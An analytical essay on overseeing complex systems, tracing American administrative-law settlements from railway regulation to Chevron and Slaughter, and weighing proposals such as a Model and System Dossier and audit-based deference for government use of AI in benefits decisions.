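# Capability, scrutability and accountability in the oversight of complex systems

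## What capability, scrutability and accountability mean

Oversight means judging a system from outside it. Courts oversee government agencies, regulators oversee banks and aircraft makers, boards oversee companies, and public bodies have recently begun to oversee artificial intelligence developers. Overseers nearly always know less about the system than the people who run it. This gap tends to widen as the system gets better at its job, because the things that improve it, such as specialist staff, long rulebooks and statistical models, also make it harder for outsiders to follow.

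Capability is how well a system can do the tasks people set for it. Scrutability is how far overseers can understand why the system acted as it did and who is responsible for it. Accountability is a relation in which an actor must explain its conduct to an overseer who can judge it and impose consequences. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, by the legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2026), describes a "capability-accountability trap" in American government. In Caputo's account, scrutability connects the two, because expertise weakens control over an agency by making it impossible for outsiders to follow what the experts do.

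### One benefits office, run three ways

Imagine a state office that pays unemployment benefit, and a cook who has lost her job and whose claim the office turns down.

In the simplest version, a clerk uses a ten-line checklist to check, for example, whether the applicant earned a set sum over the past year, lost her job through no fault of her own, and is available for work. If the clerk rejects the cook for earning too little, she can respond with the payslips that the clerk overlooked. A judge can redo the whole decision in a quarter of an hour, and a legislator can read the list and decide that the sum is too high. But the office is not very good at its job. The list doesn't cover a cook who had two part-time jobs in two states, or one who says her employer stopped giving her shifts when he says she quit, and the clerk will get many such cases wrong.

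So the state replaces the checklist with a thousand pages of rules and has programmers turn them into software. The new rules cover people with two jobs in two states. The cook cannot read the thousand pages, but a benefits lawyer can check the rule that disqualified her if the notice cites it. A judge can compare that rule with the statute. A legislator can question any page but is unlikely to understand how the pages work together.

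Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, as Citron recounts in *Technological Due Process* (2008). One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast and cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that were in neither federal nor state law. A newspaper reported problems with the cancer patients' coverage in May 2005, but the rule wasn't corrected until March 2007. The system did not record the facts and rules behind each decision, so claimants had little to contest at a hearing. Still, each incorrect rule was code written by a person, and someone else could read it, compare it with the law and correct it.

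That is no longer true in the third version, where the state gives the claims to a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The developer of such a model runs an automatic training process that adjusts a huge set of numbers, the weights, until the model predicts text well and then performs tasks well. No programmer writes the model's rules or chooses individual weights, and no line among the weights contains the earnings rule. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, test it and measure what happens inside it. But the weights come with no explanation, and researchers have managed to put only parts of their workings into human terms, so a judge who ordered the developer to hand over the weights would have the complete mechanism but would not learn from it why the cook lost.

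Chains of thought and system cards are easier to read. A chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. An overseer can read it, but experiments are needed to establish how faithfully it reflects the computation that produced the answer. A system card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. It describes the model in general, so a legislator will not learn from it how often the local benefits office wrongly refuses benefits to cooks.

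The cook gets a clear letter from the office that covers both of her jobs and her employer's story. She and a judge can each check the facts in it and the rule it cites, which is in one respect an improvement on the thousand pages. But neither can tell from the letter whether the stated grounds decided the outcome. The legislator can still read the statute and the office's instructions to the model, but no document explains how the model applies them. The legislator's best question is how often the office gets claims wrong, which can be answered only if someone has counted the errors.

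Counting a system's errors can test what officials say about it. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Wisconsin, with a backlog of 770,000 unemployment claims, worked with Google to train a machine-learning model on four million claims that people had already decided. The model, a narrower tool than a frontier model, estimated how likely each claim on hold was to be approved, and the software then either lifted the hold or left the case to staff. Officials stressed that it denied nobody. The head of the unemployment division said that the AI had taught itself all the eligibility rules and had made no mistakes. State auditors found that the department had relied on its initial testing and had no proper procedure for monitoring accuracy afterwards. Projected weekly error rates over six months ranged from 5.5% to 26.8%.

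It is unclear whether human staff do better. The federal measure of error in such decisions is 29% to 33%, but it also counts procedural faults such as a poor explanation. The model's error range still casts serious doubt on "no mistakes", and obtaining it didn't require understanding any of the model's decisions. A system too complicated to follow is also not necessarily capable. Michigan's automated fraud detector accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants, and 93% of the accusations were wrong.

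### Knowing why and knowing who

Scrutability has two parts. Decisional scrutability, in Caputo's terms, is whether outsiders can understand the reasons, evidence and assumptions behind a particular decision. Responsibility scrutability is whether they can identify the official or institution responsible for it. With the ten-line checklist, the cook has both. In Colorado, a patient's lawyer who found the offending rule could fully understand the refusal but still not know who had made the policy. The programmers had in effect made it, not the legislature, and Citron points out that they had neither the authority nor the expertise to do so.

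Accountability can also exist without scrutability. A state could pass a law that makes the head of the benefits office answerable for everything the model does. The cook would then know whom to blame, but she still wouldn't know why she lost.

Having a person review a model's recommendations can obscure how a decision was made and who is accountable for it. In Nevada, according to Ho and colleagues, generative AI gathers the data on an unemployment claim and recommends an outcome for a staff member to consider. The state also planned a tool for appeals that would reportedly cut the time for a determination from several hours to five minutes, with human review of every decision. A former deputy director at the US Department of Labor was uneasy about reviewers who need only tick a box while under pressure to clear a backlog. Five minutes leaves little time to read a hearing transcript, so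 the reviewer's name on the file is weak evidence that the reviewer made the decision.

### What accountability adds

Suppose the cook knows that the clerk misread her payslip, can prove it, and knows the clerk's name. If the office allows no appeal and no court or ombudsman will hear her, she still can't get the mistake corrected or the clerk held to account.

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, his word for the overseer. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Scholars have disputed the last element. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information. He prefers the milder word "consequences" so that the definition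 includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

On this definition, accountability requires more than transparency. An office that publishes everything it has is accountable only if a particular body has the job of examining the material and the standing to respond. Caputo uses the word more broadly, to cover both democratic control and legality. The narrower sense is more practical because one can tell whether an arrangement qualifies by looking at it.

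Understanding does not supply accountability, but Caputo holds that accountability requires understanding, since nobody can meaningfully review or sanction an action that they can neither understand nor attribute. This seems mostly right, though the two halves of scrutability are not equally necessary. A legislature could fine the benefits office a fixed sum for every wrongful refusal without asking what caused it. The scheme would need someone to recognise wrongful refusals and someone to fine, but no insight into the model. However, it would omit the explanation included in Bovens's definition, making it much harder to find the fault before the next wrongful refusal.

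Consequences can also apply to the system itself. South Africa's High Court found the automated vetting for a social relief grant unconstitutional and invalid, as the legal scholar Mark Gaffley explains in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The government appealed, and the appeal was still pending in August 2026.

### Secrecy, inexperience and complexity

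Overseers fail to understand systems for different reasons, which call for different remedies. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy by companies or states, the observer's lack of technical training, and a mismatch between how machine-learning systems work at scale and how people reason, which makes the systems hard for even experts to understand.

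Disclosure can remedy secrecy. In March 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, sued the US government for information about a Medicare programme that uses AI in deciding whether to approve treatments in advance. Records the group obtained revealed further problems, as Cohen and Guariglia (2026) report in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. People outside the programme could understand the records once they had them.

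Disclosure is necessary but not sufficient when the observer lacks expertise. If the office publishes its thousand pages, the cook is hardly better off until a lawyer or an advice centre reads them for her. The problem is harder when even the lawyer's own expert can't understand the documents, because there is no one else to pass them to. Manheim and Homewood (2025) make a related point about human reviewers in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*. Further review helps when a reviewer misses an error through ordinary fallibility, but more review of the same sort doesn't help when the reviewer lacks the understanding to detect that type of failure.

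These sources of opacity can occur together. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, reports that the British Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, one to summarise the case and one to search country information. The Home Office does not tell claimants that AI has summarised their case. It could do so by adding a sentence to a letter, but that would not make the summaries more accurate. The investigation also found that Home Office specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

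The computer scientist Joshua Kroll (2018) does not accept that complexity is a separate source of opacity. In *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, he argues that no system is wholly inscrutable. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is fit for that purpose, so an overseer can examine the design goals, tests and outcomes even when the mechanism is obscure. He notes that aviation systems are also complex but still come with robust guarantees of safety. If a controller cannot explain why a system is adequate, Kroll would call that malpractice rather than a mystery of the technology.

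Kroll's argument predates frontier AI, but much of it still holds, and the Wisconsin figures are the sort of evidence he has in mind. It is weaker in two places. First, a developer doesn't train a general-purpose model for any one task, so the benefits office has to judge whether the model is fit to decide unemployment claims, and may be poorly placed to do so. Second, the cook cannot tell from good results over many claims whether hers was among the mistakes. Kroll accepts something like this, since he wants policy to require the assumptions and tests behind a system rather than an explanation of its every action.

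### Checking the decision and checking the file

An overseer can review the office's treatment of the cook in two ways. Substantive review means checking whether the decision was correct, in this case whether she was entitled to the money. Procedural review means checking whether the office took the required steps and documented them, for example by sending her a notice with reasons, offering a hearing and recording which version of the model it used. A judge can do a procedural review without knowing anything about machine learning, so it becomes more attractive as systems become more capable. A record, disclosure or audit that overseers rely on in place of substantive review is a procedural proxy.

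A record documents what the office considered, tested and decided, so that others can check it later. For the cook's claim, it would include her application and payslips, the employer's statement, the rule, the reasons, the date and the name of the responsible official. For offices that use AI, Caputo proposes adding a "Model and System Dossier" to document the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and successive versions.

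A disclosure is information that an agency or developer gives to the public or a regulator, such as a published error rate or a system card. The discloser chooses the contents unless a law specifies them.

In an audit, someone who did not do the work checks whether stated claims or standards are met. This requires a standard, a sample of the work and a finding. An audit can be entirely procedural, as when the auditor only confirms that a monitoring policy exists, or it can examine the substance of the work. In 1978 the auditors of the US Congress, now called the Government Accountability Office, tested the telephone line that the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax agency, ran for taxpayers, and found about 87% of the answers correct. In their 1987 report, 38% of answers were wrong or incomplete. They had improved both their questions and their sampling in between, so the worse result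 may reflect a decline in the service or a harder test. According to Ho and colleagues, the auditors conceded that "no one knows what constitutes a representative set" of questions. An overseer who sees only the final percentage has to trust the auditors' choice of questions and sampling.

Caputo expects procedural review to work best for decisions like the cook's, where officials apply fairly definite criteria to a great many cases and a court can at least check that they applied the right ones. Even then, a complete file helps her only if offices that decide badly find it hard to produce one. When is that true, and so when can a procedural proxy replace substantive review?

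## How American courts came to check procedure instead of substance

In 1887 Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern federal regulator, to oversee the railways. Judges soon had to rule on freight rates that they could not work out for themselves. Caputo dates the capability-accountability trap to 1887. In this trap, a new technology creates problems that only experts can handle, and once overseers can no longer follow the experts' work, they settle for checking what they can.

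Caputo describes three such settlements, which grew out of the railways, the Depression and the regulation of pollution and nuclear risk. Lawmakers and judges used the same three devices each time: they decided which institution had final authority over which questions, reviewed the record of how an agency had reached its decision, and forced companies and agencies to disclose information.

### From freight rates to the Administrative Procedure Act

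In August 1871 a speeding locomotive hit a stationary passenger train at Revere, near Boston, and killed twenty-nine people. The railway was liable for negligence, but investigators found that it had broken no existing law. Prices were harder to regulate than safety. Rates inside Illinois could ruin Iowa farmers who shipped to Chicago, but no state could regulate beyond its own border, and neither judges nor legislators knew how to calculate a "just and reasonable" rate for a particular line.

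The new Commission tried to set rates itself until 1897, when the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never expressly given it the power. Congress granted that power in statutes of 1906 and 1910, and the courts then worked out what they could still review. In *Illinois Central* (1910) the Supreme Court told judges not to question the "wisdom" of a Commission order unless it was so arbitrary as to be invalid. In *Goodrich Transit* (1912) it upheld orders that made carriers keep uniform accounts and file full reports. In *Louisville & Nashville* (1913), a case about discriminatory rates, it held that judges could not review the Commission's conclusions, even if they rested on bad economics. Judges could examine the record of its proceedings to see whether it had treated the parties fairly and had enough evidence, and they could reject a rate fixed without any.

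The Depression raised the same problem on a larger scale. By 1933 more than 13 million Americans were out of work. The government created over twenty agencies in two years, and the Social Security programme used punch cards to register 26 million workers in four months. Farmers could not easily check the statistical models behind their crop quotas. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down parts of the main recovery statute, partly because Congress had handed over too much of its power. The Court gave way in 1937, under President Roosevelt's threat to add justices of his own choosing.

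Congress wrote the resulting compromise into the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which still governs most federal agencies. The Act divides their work into rulemaking, which produces general rules, and adjudication, which decides individual cases, and sets out steps for each. To make an ordinary rule, an agency publishes a proposal, takes written comments from anyone, answers the significant ones and issues the final rule with a short statement of its basis. Anyone the rule harms can usually challenge it in court. The Supreme Court had already held in *Chenery* (1943) that an agency must defend its action on the grounds it gave at the time. The agency's lawyers therefore can't supply better reasons once somebody has sued, which makes the record much more useful to a judge.

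### Leaded petrol and two judges

From the 1960s, Congress asked agencies questions it could not answer itself, such as how much lead in the air endangers health. One statute allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973, the EPA ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon by 1979, and the makers of lead additives sued.

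In January 1975 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington struck the rule down as arbitrary. The judges found that the agency had not shown that lead from cars caused a significant health hazard to a substantial part of the population, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). Two months later the full court threw out that ruling. It reheard the case and upheld the rule in 1976, with four judges dissenting.

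The opinions collected in OpenJurist's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* examine the science in detail. In one study, women who lived 3.7 metres from a busy highway had an average blood lead level of 23.1 micrograms, against about 17.5 for women further away. In a second neighbourhood, the same researchers found no real difference between women at 33.5 metres and women at 457 metres. The manufacturers argued that this made the whole study equivocal, but the court sided with the EPA. Lead in the air fell by more than 60% within the first 100 feet (about 30 metres), so both groups in the second neighbourhood lived too far from the highway for a difference to show.

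A patient layman can follow that argument, but the first three judges had also gone through the scientific evidence and had concluded that the agency made "clear errors of judgment". Chief Judge David Bazelon, who voted to uphold the rule, thought such disagreement was bound to happen. He wrote that when judges weigh technical evidence themselves, those with opposing views can each produce a plausible but simplistic account of it. He called such review "dangerously unreliable" when done by "technically illiterate judges". Courts would do more good, he argued, by making agencies follow a process that exposes their reasoning to scientists and the public, though he accepted that a court could sometimes find a scientific decision irrational.

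Judge Harold Leventhal also voted to uphold the rule, but he read Bazelon as telling judges to give up on substance whenever a case became technical, and he thought they had no right to do so. In his view, Congress had delegated its powers so broadly, and courts had allowed this, because judges would check that agencies stayed within the law and acted rationally. Judges could do this by learning enough background to tell whether the agency's reasoning held together, as they already did in patent cases, without settling the science themselves. "Better no judicial review at all than a charade", he wrote, meaning review that gave an agency the court's approval without real examination.

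A speaker in a talk published by the D.C. Bar called this the "debate of the decade". *Ethyl* complicates Bazelon's argument, because the judges disagreed about procedure as well as substance. The EPA had stopped taking formal comments in March 1973. Studies of children in Newark, Philadelphia, Chicago and Rochester reached the agency only in October and November, shortly before it issued the rule under a court order to decide within thirty days. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, dissenting, considered these studies crucial and complained that nobody had been able to criticise them. The majority replied that the studies had played no part in the decision. Bazelon found the record so poorly organised that the court had to reconstruct the agency's steps by "inference and surmise".

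Even so, the procedural disagreement was easier to resolve. Anyone can check whether a study is dated after comments closed, but few people can judge what a given amount of lead does to a child. Overseers can therefore review procedure more reliably than substance, though a study that arrives too late for comment may still be right.

### What the Supreme Court left standing

Bazelon's approach reached the Supreme Court through a dispute about nuclear waste. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's predecessor had made a rule on how to count the environmental effects of the uranium fuel cycle when licensing reactors. It published its survey and background documents in advance, held a two-day hearing, received comments from more than forty people and organisations, and kept the record open for another thirty days. It did not allow opponents to cross-examine its experts or demand internal documents.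 The appeals court in Washington overturned the rule because it thought these procedures were inadequate, although the agency appeared to have done more than the 1946 Act required.

In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court, holding that courts may not normally add procedures to those Congress has laid down. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Vermont Yankee* (1978) quotes the Court's rebuke to the appeals court for "judicial intervention run riot". A footnote in the judgment left the appeals court free to decide on remand that the rule itself was arbitrary. Judges could therefore still reject an unreasonable result, but could no longer use Bazelon's remedy of ordering a better process.

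Two decisions of 1983 indicate how much that power mattered. The nuclear rule returned to the Supreme Court in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (summarized by InforMEA, a United Nations portal for environmental law). The agency had assumed that permanent storage of the waste would have no significant effect on the environment, although some of it would need to be isolated for hundreds of thousands of years. The justices upheld the assumption, reasoning that courts should defer when an agency must make predictions under such uncertainty. But in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* they rejected another agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because it had not properly explained why it didn't simply require airbags. A court applying *State Farm* asks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem,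 dealt with reasonable alternatives and gave adequate reasons for changing course.

Leventhal's substantive review thus survived, but mainly as a review of the agency's written reasoning. Such a review is good at catching omissions, because a judge can notice that an agency has ignored the obvious alternative without knowing any engineering. It is much worse at catching scientific errors when the agency has discussed every alternative.

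The following year, in *Chevron*, the justices extended deference to agencies' interpretations of statutes. The case concerned whether a "stationary source" of pollution meant a single piece of equipment or a whole plant. During deliberations, Justice John Paul Stevens reportedly told colleagues, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The justices held that where Congress had not directly settled such a question, courts should accept any reasonable interpretation by the agency.

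Meanwhile, Congress and the White House were requiring agencies to provide more information. The Freedom of Information Act of 1966 gave the public access to government files, later statutes required studies of environmental effects, and from 1981 a White House office reviewed major rules and required an analysis of their costs and benefits. An agency that wanted to make an important rule now had to meet all these requirements as well as those of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

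### Three years to change one number

In 2024 the EPA tightened the national air standard for fine particles (PM2.5), such as soot and dust. The revision took three years. The agency had to process 700,000 comments, and it published a preamble of about 200 pages, though the 1946 Act requires only a "concise general statement". Caputo uses this as an example of the "scrutability tax", his term for the delay, expense and defensive paperwork caused by procedures meant to make government easier to check.

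Caputo thinks that litigation drives much of this burden. Companies that deal with an agency regularly send comments designed to set up a later lawsuit, since a court may strike down a rule if the agency fails to answer one good objection. The agency responds by documenting everything. Its lawyers pay most attention to detailed submissions that resemble a future court case, and much less to a letter from the parent of an asthmatic child. Each requirement makes one decision easier to review, but together they produce a file that only specialists can read. He also points out that many such rules contain a choice of values, such as how much money society should spend to prevent a given amount of illness, and a complete file can't make that choice legitimate.

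But the example doesn't show how much of the three years was due to procedure, because some of the time went on science that the EPA would have had to assess anyway. The leaded petrol rule also took nearly three years, before *State Farm* and White House cost-benefit review. The EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering the rule and issued it in November 1973. It might have taken longer without the court's thirty-day order. Two rules prove little, but these two give no sign that half a century of added procedure made the process slower.

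Lawyers use the word ossification for the idea that procedure has made rulemaking slow and rigid. *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), by Jason and Susan Yackee, examined rules issued by the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990 and found mixed and fairly weak evidence of a serious or widespread problem. Richard Pierce, a professor of administrative law, replied with *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*. Caputo cites Pierce's reply but doesn't discuss the Yackees' results, and this omission weakens an argument that relies heavily on accumulated procedure.

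Both sides could be largely right. Most of a department's rules are routine and nobody sues over them, so a few very slow ones would hardly affect the overall figures. Records of completed rules also omit those that officials never started because they expected a fight. The evidence doesn't support the claim that procedure has slowed rulemaking in general, but it is compatible with a heavy burden on contested rules, which are often the most important.

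Nicholas Bagley, another administrative lawyer, attacks the procedures themselves in *The Procedure Fetish* (2019). He doubts that more procedure makes agencies more legitimate or protects them from capture by industry, though lawyers assume it does both. He thinks reformers should be more willing to remove procedures. Caputo borrows Bagley's point that agencies learn to produce paper trails that will survive review instead of making better decisions. But Caputo is less willing than Bagley to remove procedures, because he sees the record as one of the few things a generalist judge can use. *State Farm* supports Caputo's view, because without a duty to give reasons, nobody could have shown from the agency's own file that it had failed to explain why it rejected airbags.

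### Making agencies simpler

Another way out of the trap is to make government simple enough for its overseers to understand. Caputo believes the Supreme Court has been trying to do this. In *Loper Bright* (2024) it overruled *Chevron*, so judges now decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (29 June 2026) it struck down a law that prevented the president from dismissing members of the Federal Trade Commission without good cause. The decision overturned *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had allowed Congress to give such commissions some independence.

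Caputo reads *Loper Bright* as moving decisions to the courts, an institution that judges understand, and *Slaughter* as making it clearer whom to blame. The *Slaughter* opinion gives him some support. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials "remain accountable to the President, and the President to the people" only if the president can remove them, as quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. Caputo also cites two cases from 2025 in which the justices sided with agencies. In one they told courts to defer to agencies on the scope of environmental studies, which reduces paperwork, and in the other they declined to revive the 1935 limits on delegation. He argues that hostility to agencies alone would not explain either decision.

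The majority gave a different reason, based on the text, structure and history of the Constitution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It reasoned that Article II gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who exercises part of that power must answer to the president and be subject to dismissal. The majority also presented the decision as the natural end of decades of cases narrowing *Humphrey's Executor*. On this reasoning, the Federal Trade Commission would have lost its independence however well voters understood its work.

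The two readings differ over the Federal Reserve, the central bank. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the justices upheld the job protection of its governors because of its "distinct historical tradition". Justices who mainly wanted comprehensible government had little reason to make this exception, because few public bodies are harder for ordinary people to follow than a central bank. Justices guided by history did have a reason, although the three dissenters found the exception poorly explained. Caputo posted a first version of his article in February, four months before the ruling, so he did not invent the trap to fit *Slaughter*, but the justices had already signalled the outcome in 2025. His theory describes a common effect of these decisions better than it explains why the justices made them.

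He doesn't think this remedy works in any case. A technical question is still technical when it moves from an agency to a court. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the result in *Slaughter*, observed that the commissions' powers still exist and have merely passed to the president. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could respond with further procedures, for instance by requiring more than a simple majority of commissioners to approve an action. That would restrain the president but slow agencies down, and it would add another layer of the kind Caputo complains about.

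### A file for the agency's AI

Federal agencies have been adopting AI while losing staff and independence. By spring 2026 they had reported 3,611 uses and classed 445 of them as high-impact. Bernard Bell warned in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?* (2021) that AI threatens core values of administrative law because it is opaque and finds correlations that make no intuitive sense. Nobody can yet read a frontier model's reasons out of its weights, so Caputo proposes that courts review how well the agency has tested the model. He adapts each of the old devices to that kind of review.

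Caputo proposed adding a Model and System Dossier to the usual record. In it, the agency would describe what the system does and how much discretion staff have over its recommendations, including whether they ever overrule it. The agency would also give error rates for different groups of people, known gaps in the training data, the results of deliberate attempts to make the system fail, and the name of whoever can authorise changes. If a supplier claims that something is a trade secret, the agency would have to say what is missing and why. A system that refuses benefits would need more documentation than one that sorts the post. Caputo drew partly on the safety documents that private AI developers already publish.

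The material-model-change trigger covers updates. A supplier may alter a model many times a year, and full public consultation on each change would make the model unusable. But retraining can change who gets a benefit, just as a new regulation can. Caputo would therefore require notice when an update substantially changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the treatment of particular groups or the basic design of the system.

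Under "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical part of a decision was reasonable if the agency had kept its Dossier and tested and monitored the system, and if someone independent had confirmed this. The audits could come from units inside the agency, from inspectors general or the Government Accountability Office, and, for the most important systems, from a central review body. An opponent could still win by identifying a specific flaw. This is close to what Bazelon wanted, except that auditors would do the technical checking that Leventhal expected of judges. Leventhal's worry about a charade still applies, because the approach depends on whether auditors find the truth.

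After *Vermont Yankee*, judges can't impose the Dossier or the trigger on their own initiative. Congress would have to require them, or agencies would have to adopt them voluntarily.

### A retrained disability model

The Social Security Administration already uses AI tools to help its staff decide disability cases, and Engstrom and Ho's *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020) examines these tools. Suppose the agency has a more powerful model that recommends an outcome for each of a million disability claims a year, and the supplier retrains it on recent cases.

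Before switching over, the agency runs both versions of the model on the same past claims. The old one recommends approving 38% of them and the new one 34%, which would mean 40,000 fewer approvals a year. The agency had said in its Dossier that any change of more than two percentage points would be material, so the trigger applies.

The net figure understates how many decisions changed. The new model refuses 6% of claimants whom the old one would have approved and approves 2% whom the old one would have refused, so 60,000 people lose and 20,000 gain. Most of those who lose have chronic pain. Tests on matched claims suggest that the new model gives less weight to work history and more to medical scans, which often show little in such cases. If equal numbers had gained and lost, the approval rate would not have changed, which is why Caputo's trigger also covers changes in reasoning and in the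 treatment of particular groups.

What the agency must do next is less clear. Caputo says it should update the Dossier, give notice and explain the expected effects, a process he describes as lighter than full public consultation. He also says that if a change in the model alters the standard in practice, the agency has amended its rule and should follow the ordinary amendment process. A model that makes chronic pain harder to prove arguably does that. Depending on which process applies, claimants could get only a notice on a website or a right to object before the new model takes effect. Caputo's four factors do not settle which changes require the ordinary process.

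Nobody can tell from the approval rate which model is right, because the old one may have been too generous. To find out, the agency could ask experienced examiners to decide a random thousand of the disputed claims without seeing either model's answer. Engstrom and Ho propose a more permanent check, in which staff decide a random share of new cases without the tool and the agency compares the results.

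Suppose the examiners agree with the new model in 800 of the thousand. A court applying deference to audit would confirm that the agency had made the comparison, set its threshold beforehand and obtained independent verification. It would then presume the model reasonable. A claimant might still overcome the presumption by showing, for example, that the examiners saw only claims with complete medical files, when most of the people who lost out had gaps in theirs. The judge could then send the case back for a better test without cancelling a million decisions in the meantime. If the model was systematically refusing eligible people, Caputo accepts that the court might have to set the decisions aside.

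Even if the audit is sound, the new model still got 200 answers in the sample wrong. If it erred at the same rate on all the disputed claims, it would be wrong about some 16,000 people a year. They would need a proper appeal based on the facts of their own cases, and a judge who had just presumed the model reasonable might be slow to believe them.

A case from Arkansas shows the kind of error a Dossier ought to catch. According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *AI as ‘Arbitrary’ Intelligence*, the state hired a company in 2016 to automate its assessments of disabled patients, and the algorithm cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone who had tested it on a few unusual patients beforehand could have spotted the error without understanding the software.

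### Whether oversight can cost less than complexity

Caputo blames procedure for much of what is wrong with government, but the Dossier, change log, independent audit and central review body he proposes sound like more procedure. He acknowledges this objection and gives three replies. First, agencies and courts will in practice absorb AI through the institutions they already have. Second, research on AI may one day let overseers verify a system's aims and reasoning directly, which would reduce the need for paperwork, though he calls this speculative. Third, and most important, he argues that oversight has in the past become more expensive at least as fast as the things overseen became more complex, and that his proposal succeeds only if AI breaks that link.

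Caputo gives no formula, but the claim is easier to examine with a simple one in which the cost of oversight is proportional to complexity raised to some exponent. If complexity rises 100-fold, the cost is multiplied by 100 raised to that exponent.

| Exponent | Rise in the cost of oversight | Cost per unit of complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10-fold | falls to a tenth |
| 1 | 100-fold | stays the same |
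| 1.2 | about 250-fold | rises about 2.5-fold |

Caputo's proposal needs audit costs to grow more slowly than model complexity, with an exponent below 1. He says plainly that if costs keep pace with complexity, the Dossier will be one more layer of sediment and his proposal will have failed. But an exponent below 1 may not be enough in practice. At 0.5, a hundredfold increase in complexity still requires the agency to find ten times the money.

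He expects the cost to grow slowly, mainly because agencies can reuse and automate an audit once somebody has designed it, and because checking an answer generally takes less work than producing one. Reuse clearly helps as the number of claims grows. To estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, auditors need a random sample of at most about 9,600 claims, and that number is almost the same whether the agency decides one million claims a year or ten million.

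Complexity increases the number of claims that auditors need to sample. If they want an equally precise estimate for each of fifty medical conditions, they need up to fifty times as many claims, and the sample grows in proportion to the number of conditions. If they suspect that the model goes wrong on particular combinations, fifty conditions make 1,225 pairs to check, and the sample grows nearly with the square of the number of conditions. Caputo tends to treat volume and complexity together, but his argument is much stronger for volume.

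Whether checking takes less work than deciding depends on the task. An examiner can confirm in seconds that a cited document is in the file, but may have to decide the claim again to check whether someone's pain really rules out desk work. Caputo suggests that AI systems could audit every decision, which would reduce the work each check takes, but the agency would then need evidence that the auditing system was accurate too. Nobody has measured the exponent for any agency, and doing so would require agreement on what counts as a unit of complexity.

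### One country's legal history

The court cases are good evidence of how judges changed their methods and what reasons they gave. Bazelon wrote that he did not trust judges with scientific evidence, so the link between not understanding an agency and reviewing its procedure has support from a judge of the time. The cases are weaker evidence that complexity caused each settlement. Caputo concedes that farmers' movements helped create the Interstate Commerce Commission, that coalition politics shaped the New Deal agencies and that the politics of deregulation contributed to *Chevron*. He claims to have identified a pattern, not to have explained it fully. The pattern is based on three episodes in one country with an unusually powerful judiciary, and he says the present upheaval doesn't fit it because no surge in the government's abilities came first.

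Lawsuits are also a poor sample of what agencies do. Judges see only the decisions that someone had the money and motive to challenge, and they rarely learn afterwards whether an agency that won was right. So the case law cannot show whether reviewing records improved decisions. In *Ethyl*, Judges Bazelon and Leventhal argued for different methods of review on the same evidence, which made the case a more direct comparison of procedural and substantive review than most. But both voted to uphold the rule, so even knowing exactly how leaded petrol affected children would not show whose method was better.

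## Theoretical arguments about explanation and checking

A one-page account of how a benefits office's model decides claims will be far simpler than the model. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that any such account must be wrong about some possible claims. Other theorists reply that an overseer often doesn't need an account of the model, because people can check a result without understanding how a machine produced it. The two positions are compatible, and which matters more for oversight depends largely on whether anyone can state exactly what the system should do.

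### Explanations shorter than the model

Rao treats a model as a function, which gives one output for each input, and an explanation as a simpler function that approximates it. The description length of a function, also called its Kolmogorov complexity, is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. This length depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. The explanation error at a given length is the smallest error of any explanation of that length or less. Error can mean the average disagreement between the explanation and the model over the inputs people expect, or the largest disagreement on any possible input.

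According to the Complexity Gap Theorem, an explanation significantly shorter than the model's description length must differ from the model on at least one input. The proof is by contradiction. If a shorter program gave the same output as the model on every input, it would be a program for the model, so the model's description length would be no greater than the length of that program. This contradicts the assumption that the program was shorter.

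Few functions have short descriptions. Suppose the benefits form consists of ten yes-or-no questions. There are 2^10, or 1,024, ways to fill it in, and a policy must approve or refuse each one, so there are 2^1024 possible policies. Suppose also that the explanation can be at most 100 bits long, or about a dozen typed characters. There are fewer than 2^101 strings of that length or shorter, and each describes at most one policy. So fewer than one policy in 2^923, a number with 278 digits, has an exact description that short.

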